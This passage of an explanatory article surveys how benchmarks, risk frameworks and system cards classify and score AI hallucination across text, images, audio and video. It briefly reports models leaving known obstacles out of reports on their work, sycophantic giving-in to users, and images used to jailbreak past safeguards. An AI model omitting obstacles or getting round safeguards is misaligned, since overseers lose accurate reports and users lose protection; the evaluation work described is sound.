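| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.87 / 9.78 | 8.66 / 8.35 | 7.81 / 7.17 | 8.41 / 8.05 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.77 / 8.18 | 7.26 / 5.48 | 4.34 / 7.05 | 8.15 / 8.66 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 8.79 / 9.43 | 3.53 / 3.41 | 2.68 / 1.68 | 3.94 / 1.65 |
| Average of 14 models | 7.43 / 8.22 | 6.36 / 6.39 | 4.88 / 4.85 | 5.22 / 4.70 |

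The models are from 2025 or earlier. On average they were best at noticing breaches of physical law and much worse at noticing when a sound didn't match its description, which people find easy. GPT-4o Audio had one of the better scores for physical violations but was far below average on everything else, so a single hallucination score would describe it badly. Small differences between models mean little, because the judges' scores for Qwen2-Audio differed by up to 2.7 points, even though AudioTrust reports that human experts agreed with its automated results more than 97% of the time.

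The test's definition is about what a model writes, but most of its tasks ask the model to notice an error already in the material. As with TrustLLM's hallucination tasks, a model could do well on these and still invent sounds in its own descriptions. None of the four scores measures how often a model would report speech in a silent recording, as Whisper does.

The definition is also hard to apply to edited sound. Li and colleagues cut and rearranged some of the clips, so the fall may come before the gunshot in a recording. A model that reports this order describes its input accurately, but its description violates causality. The same problem arises when TrustGen's definition is applied to a picture of water flowing upwards.

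### Errors that no single frame can show

Imagine a 20-second video of the kitchen. A woman fills the kettle for five seconds, puts it on the stove and takes a cup from a shelf. A model could make these errors without inventing a single object:

| What the model writes | Kind of error |
|---|---|
| She takes a cup and then fills the kettle. | Wrong order |
| She puts the kettle on the stove and wipes the counter. | Invented event |
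| The tap runs throughout the video. | Wrong duration |

The kettle, cup, counter and tap all appear in the video, so a test like CHAIR, which looks only for invented objects, would detect no error. No single frame can disprove the first sentence, because both actions take place. Disproving the second requires watching the whole video. A model that receives only one frame every few seconds may have to infer what happened in between, and wiping the counter is plausible in a kitchen.

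Scoring the order of events is harder than counting objects. Suppose a video shows events A, B, C and D, and a model reports D, A, B, C. All four events appear in the video, so a count of invented events gives a perfect result. Three of the six pairs of events are in the wrong order, so a score based on pairs gives 50%, while a test that requires the exact sequence gives zero.

Trustworthiness benchmarks for video differ in how they classify such errors, as do those for text and images. VMDT, by Potter and colleagues, covers models that describe videos and models that generate them, and like MMDT it makes hallucination its own category. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) extends TrustLLM's categories, so false descriptions come under truthfulness. It found that open models sometimes beat proprietary ones on truthfulness but were less trustworthy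 overall.

The categories are loose enough that researchers describe the same framework differently. Potter and colleagues list DecodingTrust among the benchmarks that cover hallucination, although none of its eight perspectives is called hallucination.

Models can also fail to match a sound to what is on screen at that moment. *Modality-Shift Contrastive Decoding for Temporally Grounded Audio-Visual Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment using clips that each show four actions. The researchers added a cue sound to the soundtrack and asked a model which action was visible when the cue sounded. They then shifted the audio so that the cue coincided with a different action. Depending on the size of the shift, the model still chose the original action in 34% to 38% of cases and the new, correct one in 23% to 29%. If the four actions were the only options, random guessing would be correct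 25% of the time.

The model clearly didn't use the timing properly, but it may still have used the sound. The shift seems to move the whole soundtrack, so the noise of the original action moves with the cue. If the cue came with the sound of chopping, the model might answer "chopping" even though the picture showed something else at that moment.

### A splash that isn't on the soundtrack

Chung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MAD*, show a model a video of a man standing in front of a boat. The model reports that he is giving fishing tips and that a fish can occasionally be heard splashing, but the soundtrack has no splash. Researchers call this a cross-modal hallucination, because one modality leads the model to invent something in another. A sound can also lead a model to report an object or event that isn't in the picture.

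A model's report of a splash can fit the picture but conflict with the soundtrack. A test that checks answers against the input therefore has to specify which part of the input each question is about.

*AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024) tests for hallucination with 2,136 videos, nearly half of which have the soundtrack of another video, and 5,302 yes-or-no questions, split evenly between the two answers. Some questions ask whether a visible object is making a sound, others ask whether something audible is also visible, and a third group asks whether the picture and sound match. Software generated the questions and answers from existing captions and labels, and people checked them.

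The six models tested in 2024 did badly. PandaGPT was the best on the first two groups of questions, with about 60% on each, and Video-LLaMA answered "yes" almost every time. Kim and colleagues then repeated the test with only the picture or only the sound, whichever the question was about:

| Model | Questions about the picture: both inputs | Picture only | Questions about the sound: both inputs | Sound only |
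|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT | 58.5% | 65.0% | 61.3% | 64.1% |
| OneLLM | 53.7% | 76.5% | 44.3% | 59.6% |
| Video-LLaMA | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 58.4% |

Removing the irrelevant input usually helped, which suggests that it had misled the models. OneLLM's large gains are weaker evidence than they look, because its developers had not trained it on picture and sound together. PandaGPT and Video-LLaMA were not trained on audio, so some of their errors about sound may simply reflect poor recognition of sounds. After training on similar questions and on captioned sounds, Video-LLaMA scored 83.9% on questions about the picture and 77.3% on questions about the sound, but only 55.6% on whether the two matched.

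Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, measured the influence of each input more directly. They took two clips with different answers to the same question and tested all four combinations of picture and sound. For each combination, they calculated how strongly the model favoured one answer over the other. Here is an invented example for the question "Is there a cello sound?", where a positive number means that the model favours "yes":

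| | Cello sound | Trumpet sound |
|---|---|---|
| Cello in the picture | 4 | 1 |
| Trumpet in the picture | 1 | −2 |

Changing the sound from cello to trumpet lowers the number by 3 whichever picture the model sees. Changing the picture also lowers it by 3. The picture's share of the total effect is therefore

3 ÷ (3 + 3) = 50%

It should be 0%, because the question is only about sound. This model would output "cello" whenever a trumpet played over a picture of a cello.

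In both families of models that Ma and Lin tested, the picture's share was close to half. Ordinary training doesn't discourage this, because the instrument in the picture is usually the one playing, so a model that names it by sight is marked correct. Ma and Lin then trained a model on the mixed combinations, where the correct answer always matched the input the question was about. The picture's share fell by 59.9%, and when picture and sound conflicted, the model followed the sound 13.7 percentage points more often.

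*When Vision Speaks for Sound* (2026) shifted, muted or swapped the soundtracks of videos and found the same reliance on pictures in current open and proprietary models. Muting is the simplest check. If a model still reports the sound of a splash when the video is silent, it can't have based that on the soundtrack.

MAD, the method that Chung and colleagues propose, needs no extra training. It first asks the model whether the question requires audio, video or both, and uses the model's confidence in each answer as a weight. Then it corrects the score of each possible next word much as Visual Contrastive Decoding does for images, but in proportion to the weight. For a single input, the calculation is

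adjusted score = score + 2.5 × weight × (score − score with degraded input)

Suppose a model is asked whether there is a splash, and the weight for audio is 0.8. "Yes" scores 3 with both the real and the degraded soundtrack, so its score stays at 3. "No" scores 2.5 with the real soundtrack and 2 with the degraded one, so its score rises to 2.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 3.5, and the model answers "No". The full method combines four versions of the input, with the picture and the sound each either intact or degraded, so every word takes extra computation.

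On AVHBench's questions about sound, MAD raised VideoLLaMA2-AV's accuracy from 75.7% to 79.7% and Qwen2.5-Omni's from 73.0% to 78.7%. On questions about the picture, Qwen2.5-Omni improved from 80.7% to 84.4%, but VideoLLaMA2-AV hardly changed. The weights seem to matter, because a simpler correction that weighted all inputs equally reduced VideoLLaMA2-AV's accuracy on sound to 66.0%. Chung and colleagues chose the factor of 2.5 using 100 examples from each dataset, which may have slightly inflated the results.

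## Official risk lists and company safety reports

Researchers designed most of the frameworks and tests described so far. Organisations that buy or regulate AI also rely on risk lists from governments and industry bodies, and on system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. These documents differ on whether hallucination is a safety issue, and they contain little about hallucinations involving images.

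In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI as part of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, which tests chatbots for harmful content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, reviews the evidence for policymakers. Recent company reports include OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's cards for its Claude models.

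| Document | Where hallucination stands | How images come in |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | One of 12 risks, called "confabulation" | A footnote calls false content mostly a problem of text outputs |
| AILuminate | Not among the 12 hazards | The safety test is text only; a draft jailbreak test adds images |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | A reliability problem, under risks from malfunctions | Misclassified images come under a different failure |
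| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Not among the seven headline safety points | The vision section tests harmful requests |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | Part of the alignment assessment (Sonnet 5) | Multimodal tasks come under capabilities (Opus 5) |

### NIST's "confabulation"

NIST defines confabulation as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The term also includes output that diverges from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts what the model wrote earlier. It therefore covers errors of both factuality, such as giving the wrong founding date for the maker of a kettle in an image, and faithfulness, such as describing a toaster that isn't in the image.

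NIST links each risk to characteristics of trustworthy AI, and it links confabulation to safety, validity and reliability, explainability, and fairness. Hallucination also appears under other risks. A false inference about someone can harm their privacy, and confabulated content can spread as misinformation. Such overlaps are less of a problem in a risk list than in a benchmark, where an error scored in three categories would count three times in the average.

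According to the footnote about text, users may want invention from a model that makes images, audio or video. A request for a dragon is one example. But the footnote is about outputs, and an image-to-text model outputs text, so a false report on an X-ray is still a central case of confabulation. A generated picture with the kettle on the wrong side of the sink also fits NIST's fuller definition, because it diverges from the prompt.

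NIST gives no error rate in its description of the risk and says the scale of the effects is difficult to estimate. One of its examples is a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

### AILuminate's hazards

The AILuminate benchmark tests whether a chatbot will produce dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable content. *AILuminate*, the paper that introduced version 1.0, lists the benchmark's 12 hazards: violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, hate, defamation, sexual content, suicide and self-harm, privacy violations, intellectual property violations, and specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law.

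The test has 24,000 prompts per language, half of them private. A group of judge models follows MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* to label each response "violating" or "non-violating". The grade depends mainly on how the model's rate of violating responses compares with that of a reference system. If the reference system gives violating responses to 2% of the prompts, a model with 5% gets "Fair", one with 2% gets "Good" and one with 0.8% gets "Very Good". "Excellent" requires less than 0.1%, regardless of the reference system's rate.

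This grade has little to do with whether a response is true. Accurate instructions for building a weapon count as a hazard. A chatbot could make up half of its answers about history and still get the top grade, because errors such as a false date for the Olympics do not count. A hallucination might count if it accused a real person of a crime (defamation) or invented a dose of medicine (specialised advice), but the results would not show that the hazard came from a hallucination.

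### Harmful content in pictures

The draft jailbreak test lets the attacker use an image as well as text, but keeps the same 12 hazards. An image can get a harmful request past a model's safeguards, for example as writing in the picture. Keeping the same hazards makes sense because the model still answers in text, so the kinds of harmful answer are the same. MLCommons is still developing a version for text-to-image models.

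MMDT lists many more categories of harmful content for models that produce images than for models that produce text. In their safety section, Xu and colleagues count 36 risk categories for text-to-image models and 13 for image-to-text models, but their introduction gives 30 and 11. The size of the test supports the count of 13. Its 1,170 image-to-text inputs are split into three scenarios of 390, which allows exactly 30 inputs for each of 13 categories but does not divide evenly by 11. The 1,080 text-to-image prompts fit either count, because 360 per scenario could mean ten for each of 36 categories or 12 for each of 30. The count of 36 is probably right too, since it appears with 13 where they describe how they built the lists.

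Xu and colleagues drew on government regulations, existing safety benchmarks, the usage policy of Stability AI (the company behind Stable Diffusion), and categories from Hive, a content moderation company. Intellectual property and gambling were among the categories where text-to-image models did worst. A picture can break a platform's rules just by showing something, such as a copyrighted character or a casino, while a text model can usually mention either without causing concern. This probably explains much of the difference in length between the two lists.

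One category on NIST's list covers only imagery that is obscene, degrading or abusive, including synthetic images of child sexual abuse and intimate images of adults made without their consent. A realistic fake can harm the person it depicts without giving anyone instructions or false advice. Even abuse images that resemble no real child can do harm, because they take investigators' time away from finding real victims.

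In MMDT, producing harmful content and hallucinating are clearly different failures. These results are for models of 2022 to 2024:

| Model | Hallucination accuracy (higher is better) | Harmful outputs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Flux (text-to-image) | 39.7%, best of 8 | 30.6%, worst of 8 |
| DALL·E 3 (text-to-image) | 38.7% | 13.8% |
| Nova Canvas (text-to-image) | 34.3% | 11.7%, best of 8 |
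| Nova Pro (image-to-text) | 46.9%, best of 10 | 26.0% |
| GPT-4V (image-to-text) | 42.2% | 1.4%, best of 10 |

Flux drew what prompts asked for most accurately, which is a disadvantage when the prompt is harmful and the model doesn't refuse. When Xu and colleagues disguised harmful requests as innocent ones, the text-to-image model DF-IF refused none of them, yet only 8.1% of its pictures were harmful. Some of the disguised prompts may have led to harmless pictures anyway, but DF-IF may also have failed to draw what they described, in which case the same weakness would lower its hallucination score and improve its safety score.

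### A question of reliability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses hallucination under reliability, meaning how far a system works as its developer or user intends. The report classes reliability as a risk from malfunctions, along with loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. It therefore treats hallucination as a safety risk, but as an ordinary malfunction rather than as harmful content.

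Its examples of hallucination all involve text: a nonexistent legal precedent, a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers, inaccurate medical information and outdated information about events. Bang and colleagues would not necessarily call outdated information a hallucination, because it can match what the model learned in training. Misclassifying an image after a change of lighting or background is listed separately, as a failure on unfamiliar inputs. MMDT similarly counts errors about blurred photographs under robustness, not hallucination.

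The report illustrates progress with a chart of scores on SimpleQA Verified, which tests short factual answers and doesn't measure faithfulness to images or documents. It also cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. That figure is more relevant to patients, but it isn't a hallucination rate, since an answer can be harmful just by leaving out a warning. The report concludes that hallucinations have generally become less likely since January 2025, but that no combination of methods makes models reliable enough for critical uses.

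### What the system cards measure

The seven headline points in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, cover subjects such as hacking ability, resistance to jailbreaks, alignment and monitoring, but none mentions hallucination. The vision section measures whether the model responds safely to forbidden requests that combine text and images, so a model could score well and still misread charts. By contrast, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 card included a missing-image test, which it classed under deception.

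Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reviews the card for OpenAI's next models, released in November. The headline points he quotes don't mention hallucination either. The closest point is that the new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, which is dishonest but doesn't involve making anything up.

GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on OpenAI's internal test, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, according to Elbadil's Arabic news report *جدل GPT-6 Astra* ("The GPT-6 Astra controversy"). OpenAI reportedly changed the published figure to 2.0% and then changed it back after the launch. A rate of 4.2% is a 66% reduction from the predecessor's, while 2.0% would be an 84% reduction.

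Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, said the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. The launch post also carried a disclaimer that scores were the maximum at any effort setting. If this applied to the hallucination test, the 4.2% rate would describe the model's best setting, and users of other settings might see more errors. The rate can be compared with Gemini 4 Argon's 4% on AA-Omniscience only if it also excludes questions the model answers correctly.

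Anthropic treats hallucination more as an alignment problem than as a capability problem. In the Claude Sonnet 5 system card, it reports hallucination and sycophancy in the alignment assessment and describes both as markedly better than in Sonnet 4.6. In the Claude Opus 5 system card, however, it lists multimodal tasks under capabilities. Anthropic may therefore count an invented citation as an alignment problem but a number invented when reading a chart as a lack of ability.

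The card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview separates factual hallucinations from input hallucinations, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*. It also defines truthfulness as asserting only what the model believes to be true. A model that sincerely misreads an X-ray is truthful by that definition but not by TrustLLM's, which requires accurate representation of the facts.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, so it would look better if judged on accuracy alone, although its net score is slightly lower.

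### The case against calling it safety

One objection to hallucination scores is that they mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safetywashing* that developers can present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety, and they checked which safety tests make this possible.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combined score accounted for about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests. They then ranked the models by the combined score and by each safety test, and calculated the rank correlation as a percentage. If four models ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 on ability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety, the correlation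 would be 80%.

| Measure (all arranged so that higher is better) | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 81.2% |
| Calibration, by Brier score | 95.5% |
| Calibration, by root-mean-square error | 20.1% |
| Resistance to sycophancy | −66.8% |

For the two calibration measures, "ability" means accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. TruthfulQA scores also had an 83.1% correlation with the amount of computation used to train the models.

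Ren and colleagues compare such figures with the average correlation between two ability tests, 67.5%. This isn't quite a fair comparison, because a combination of 12 tests is less noisy than any single test and so correlates better with everything. Suppose we add a thirteenth ability test that has a correlation of 67.5% with each of the others. If all 12 have equal weight, its correlation with their combined score is

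12 × 0.675 ÷ √(12 + 12 × 11 × 0.675) = 8.1 ÷ 10.06 = 81%

TruthfulQA's result is almost the same, so the fairer comparison still supports Ren and colleagues. TruthfulQA behaved like another ability test in their sample.

The calibration results depend heavily on the choice of measure. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model answers two-choice questions with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both have a calibration error of 0, but their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.24 and 0.09, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A company could therefore improve its Brier score by training a more capable model, without improving its calibration.

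Ren and colleagues found nearly the same contrast in image classifiers, with correlations of 98.5% for the Brier score and 15.2% for the other measure. They did not test hallucination in models that describe images. MultiTrust's correlation of 0.60 between trustworthiness and general ability is consistent with these results, but MultiTrust covers far more than hallucination.

A correlation also doesn't show why two scores rise together. The developers of the most capable models may be the ones who work hardest on truthfulness. TruthfulQA is a narrow test, and its multiple-choice form gives no credit for abstaining. On AA-Omniscience, the most accurate model did not have the lowest hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues argue that more capable models can keep hallucinating as long as training and tests reward guessing. The objection is therefore strong against tests of factual accuracy,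 but much weaker against tests of whether a model recognises what it doesn't know.

### The case for calling it safety

NIST's definition of risk combines how likely an event is with how serious its consequences are, regardless of the cause. If a model reports a nonexistent tumour and a patient has an unnecessary operation, the patient is injured whether the error came from weak vision, learned language patterns or a bad guess. The same is true of a driver whose car brakes hard for a pedestrian who isn't there.

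Better models don't automatically reduce total harm. Suppose a model misreads 2% of 10,000 scans, making 200 errors. Its successor misreads 0.5%, so hospitals use it for 100,000 scans, and errors rise to 500. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how greater reliability has led to much wider commercial use, which is the first part of this pattern. Whether patients are worse off depends on who would otherwise have read the additional 90,000 scans, and how well.

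If false readings belong under safety because they can cause injury, a safety test for scans has to count omissions as well as inventions. Omissions seldom count as hallucinations, yet overlooking a real tumour or pedestrian can be more dangerous than inventing one. The test would also have to weigh errors by their consequences, since CHAIR's rules treat an invented toaster and an invented tumour as the same error.

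The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ren and colleagues want to identify research that makes models safer than ordinary progress would, while a hospital needs to know how often a model will be wrong about its patients. Hallucination can be a safety risk for the hospital even if a lower hallucination score doesn't show that the developer did special safety work. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting how closely each new safety benchmark correlates with general ability, which would help readers judge whether a better score reflects safety work or general progress.

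## How the tests differ between text, images and sound

Disagreements about where hallucination belongs are partly disagreements about how to test for it. The main tests differ in the references they use to check answers and in how they provoke errors, select items and score answers. They also differ widely in how they treat a model that declines to answer.

| Test | Reference | What provokes errors | Choice of items | Scoring | Abstention |
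|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM (hallucination tasks) | Answer key | Common false beliefs, texts with planted errors | Two existing datasets | Accuracy | No credit |
| AA-Omniscience | Known facts | Hard questions | Version 1.1 dropped the easy ones | Right answers minus wrong ones | Neutral |
| CHAIR | Object labels and human captions | Nothing deliberate | Everyday photographs | Share of objects or captions with an invention | Costs nothing |
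| POPE | Object labels | Absent objects that are common or suit the scene | 500 photographs with more than three labelled objects | Accuracy and F1 | No such option |
| MultiTrust (truthfulness) | The image or known facts | False details, illusions, misleading images | Adapted datasets and new images | Keywords or GPT-4 | Usually wrong |
| MMDT (hallucination) | The image or the prompt | Six scenarios, such as false premises | Mostly items that other models failed | Software or a judge model | Usually wrong |
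| TrustGen (truthfulness) | Facts, the image or the prompt | Pictures that defy common sense, pressure from the user | Old and newly generated items | Mostly judge models | Credit only in text models' honesty tests |
| Phantom-0 | The fact that no image exists | A missing image | Ten questions in each of 20 categories | Judge model | The only right response |
| *Careless Whisper* | The recording | Nothing deliberate | Interviews, with and without aphasia | People check suspicious transcripts | Silence is right when nobody speaks |
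| AudioTrust | Physical laws, the sound and its description | Impossible or mislabelled sounds | 320 samples of four kinds | Two judge models, from 0 to 10 | No separate credit |

In MultiTrust, Zhang and colleagues give no credit for a refusal in truthfulness tasks but reward one in many safety, fairness and privacy tasks. They often detect refusals with a list of words and phrases that includes "sorry", "however" and "No,". MMDT's rule for misleading questions accepts any answer that contains a negative word. The reply "No, there is no toaster" could therefore count as a refusal under MultiTrust's rule and as a successful correction under MMDT's.

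The source of the reference labels also affects scores. Li and colleagues built a second version of POPE using objects that a program, rather than people, had identified in the photographs. On the adversarial questions, MiniGPT-4's F1 fell from 71.4% to 62.7%. The program divided scenes into finer parts than the human annotators had, which made the questions harder.

The choice of test items also affects the measured hallucination rate. Rohrbach and colleagues tested one captioning model on photographs containing pairs of objects that had never appeared together in its training captions. Of its captions for these photographs, 11.3% included an invented object, compared with 8.4% on the ordinary test set.

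### Following the toaster

Suppose a user asks an image-to-text model to describe a photograph of a kitchen, and the model mentions a toaster that isn't there. CHAIR would count the toaster as an invented object. MultiTrust would class the error as an inherent deficiency, and MMDT and TrustGen would class it as a hallucination. VHELM, which uses POPE's questions, would put it under visual perception.

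All five would give the model a lower score. Their labels differ because CHAIR uses only the output, MultiTrust sorts errors by cause, MMDT sorts them largely by what someone did to the input, and VHELM sorts them by the ability a task requires.

If the user asks of the same photograph, "What colour is the toaster?", and the model answers "silver", the invented object is the same but the question is now leading. MultiTrust now classifies the error as a misguided mistake. Fang and colleagues would now call it a failure of truthfulness rather than a hallucination, but it would still be a hallucination under MMDT. POPE can't detect this kind of error, because "Is there a toaster in the image?" doesn't assume that there is one. If the model first denies that there is a toaster and then gives in when the user insists, the error becomes sycophancy, which TrustGen tests only in text models.

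People also find such errors hard to sort. Fang and colleagues divided their misleading images into eight kinds of deception. Annotators agreed more than 85% of the time on some kinds, such as hidden information, but only about 70% on optical illusions and imitations of the truth.

Suppose a user asks what colour a toaster is but forgets to attach the photograph, and the model answers "silver". That answer counts as a mirage in Phantom-0, as deception in OpenAI's missing-image test and as a failure to abstain in some other studies. *Seeing Is Solving*, a study of maths tutoring, gave six models 376 middle-school problems with and without their images to test whether the models would decline to answer when an image they needed was missing.

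The researchers first sorted the problems by the role of the image and kept only those that required it. Without this sorting, a correct answer to a question with no image could come from legitimate use of the text, a lucky guess or a mirage. For example, a model can reasonably explain what a toaster does without a photograph, but it can't identify the colour of a particular toaster.

If a text-to-image model draws a toaster that the prompt never mentioned, neither MMDT's basic object test nor TrustGen's prompt-following test counts it as an error. Chen and colleagues would count the toaster as a hallucination if the prompt had ruled one out. They would also count some errors unrelated to the objects in the prompt, such as an X-ray of the abdomen when the user wanted one of the lungs.

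Hallucinations involving sound can take several forms. If a model watches a silent video of a kitchen and reports the click of a toaster, researchers call it a cross-modal hallucination. If a speech-to-text model adds "the toast is ready" during a pause, the usual score counts it as four inserted words. AudioTrust, which mainly tests whether a model notices faults in a recording, would probably miss both errors.

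### Why the percentages can't be ranked

One figure from each test shows how little the numbers have in common:

| Test | Result | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM | GPT-4, 84% | Multiple-choice questions answered correctly |
| AA-Omniscience | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly |
| CHAIR | Best model of 2018, 7.4% | Captions with an invented object |
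| POPE | InstructBLIP, 74% | Adversarial yes-or-no questions answered correctly |
| MultiTrust | InternLM-XC2, 93% | Yes-or-no questions about objects answered correctly |
| MMDT | GPT-4o, 14% | Hard questions about objects answered correctly |
| TrustGen | GPT-4o, 88% | Questions about whether objects exist answered correctly |
| Phantom-0 | Models of 2025, over 60% | Questions answered as if an image were present |
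| *Careless Whisper* | Whisper, 1.4% | Speech segments with an invented phrase |
| AudioTrust | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 8.9 out of 10 | A judge's rating for spotting physical violations |

A high figure is good in some rows and bad in others. Even if that were consistent, the figures wouldn't be comparable, because the questions differ. For example, GPT-4o scored 14% on a set of open questions about objects that three other models had failed, and 88% on a set that mainly required it to decide whether something was in the picture.

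Whisper's 1.4% isn't directly comparable to the best captioning model's 7.4% because the units are different. Whisper's unit is a segment of speech, which is about a sentence long. Whisper also mostly copies what someone said, while a captioning model has to choose what to mention. A captioning model can therefore lower its rate by mentioning less, but a speech-to-text model that leaves out words makes a different error.

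Length affects the hallucination rate more when the unit is a whole caption than when it is a single mentioned object. When Li and colleagues changed the wording of their prompt, mPLUG-Owl's average caption grew from 36 words to 99. The share of captions with an invented object rose from 25% to 77%, while the share of invented objects among all those mentioned in the same captions rose from 15% to 30%.

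The mix of questions matters as well. Imagine a model that recognises every object in a photograph and wrongly reports 10% of the absent objects it is asked about. Its behaviour never changes in these four tests:

| Test design | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Half the objects are present, as in POPE | 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 90% | 95% |
| Two in five are present, as in MultiTrust | 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 90% | 94% |
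| One in four is present | 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 90% | 92.5% |
| Only questions that the model has already failed | 0% if it repeats its errors | 0% |

A hallucination score may also be a poor measure of how useful a model is. On another collection of images, MiniGPT-4 beat LLaVA on POPE by 72.5% to 66.6%, but LLaVA did better at visual question answering, by 50.5% to 38.7%. Li and colleagues suggest this is because LLaVA was trained on complex questions about images, while MiniGPT-4 was trained only on captions.

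### Humanity's First Exam

Most of these tests also score each answer separately, so they don't show whether a model would give the same answer again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a test of consistency on questions that people find easy. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions, and its makers at Google ran it on 18 models.

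*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the exam's questions include an image and 228 are text only. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. Google keeps 432 of the questions private to discourage developers from training on the answers.

Kelly and colleagues started with social media posts about basic mistakes by AI models, then wrote new questions of similar kinds. Each original question had to be simple to explain and solvable without expert knowledge, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to seem absurd. At least one of five models from the first half of 2026 also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts.

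This last filter is much milder than MMDT's, since a question could pass with 19 right answers out of 20. If each of the five models had a 2% chance of getting a question wrong on each attempt, the question would pass about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%). But the filter removes questions that models always get right, so the scores don't measure error rates in everyday use.

On a single attempt, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Under the stricter main score, a model gets credit for a family of four questions only if it answers all of them correctly in each of four attempts. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score.

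Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, gives results for individual models:

| Model | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% |
| Weakest of the 18 | 18.6% |

Some of the drop from single-attempt accuracy would occur even if errors fell at random. A model that is right 97% of the time would then give 16 right answers in a row only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The five best models did far better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, was right 97.8% of the time on a single attempt. With random errors it would have given 16 right answers in a row 70% of the time, but it did so 92.4% of the time.

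This clustering matters for tasks with many steps, where, as Rojas points out, small error rates add up. With random errors, a model that is right 97% of the time at each step would fail more than half of all 23-step tasks. With clustered errors, it would complete many of these tasks reliably and fail others repeatedly, so repeating a question would be a weaker check than the single-attempt accuracy suggests.

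People aren't perfectly consistent on these questions either. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and 50 of the 136 questions got one wrong answer. The raters' average accuracy was 90.8%, which the best models beat on a single attempt. Without a human score for 16 answers in a row, we can't tell whether people would be more consistent than the models.

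### Most of the errors were visual

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects another 23%. Images appeared in 58% of the questions, so a model was roughly twice as likely to be wrong on a question with an image as on one without. The difference would be larger if some of the other errors also involved images.

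Many of these errors, including wrong positions and counts, would qualify as hallucinations in other tests, but Kelly and colleagues treat them as failures of reliability. Their test therefore provides some of the best recent evidence about visual hallucination, even though it has no hallucination category.

Kelly and colleagues found that giving models more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This is probably because a model can reread a question as often as it needs to, but can't use reasoning to recover a detail it failed to extract from the image. In earlier experiments on misleading images, step-by-step reasoning could even lower accuracy, but Kelly and colleagues used plainer questions and newer models.

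*VRIQ* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, traced about 56% of failures to perception alone, 43% to perception and reasoning together, and 1% to reasoning alone. Better reasoning alone would therefore have prevented very few of the errors.

Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that models fail, so the 73% may partly reflect where they found such questions most easily. *HumanSightBench* (2026) is less open to this objection. It argues that a test should establish what people can see independently of how models perform. It collected 2,876 questions that ordinary people can answer reliably, checked that the text alone didn't give the answers away, and still found consistent weaknesses in the models it tested.

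### How reliable are the judges?

If models make most of their simple mistakes on images, we might expect judge models that have to look at the image to be worse at grading answers about images than answers about text. A judge that only compares a model's answer with a written answer key, as GPT-4 did in MultiTrust's truthfulness tasks, is doing a text task even if the question was about a photograph.

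In a sample of open answers, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between GPT-4's ratings and human ratings. That is a good result, but a correlation doesn't show a constant error. A judge that rated every answer one point too high would still have a correlation of 1 with a perfect judge.

These are results from three studies that compared judges with people:

| Judge and task | Agreement with people |
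|---|---|
| HalluHard's judge: does the cited source exist, with the right details? | 97.0% |
| HalluHard's judge: does the source support the claim? | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o: which of two answers about a misleading image is better? | 57% |
| TruthfulJudge, a model trained for this task: the same choice | 88.4% |
| MMDT's rule: does the answer contain a negative word? | 93% |

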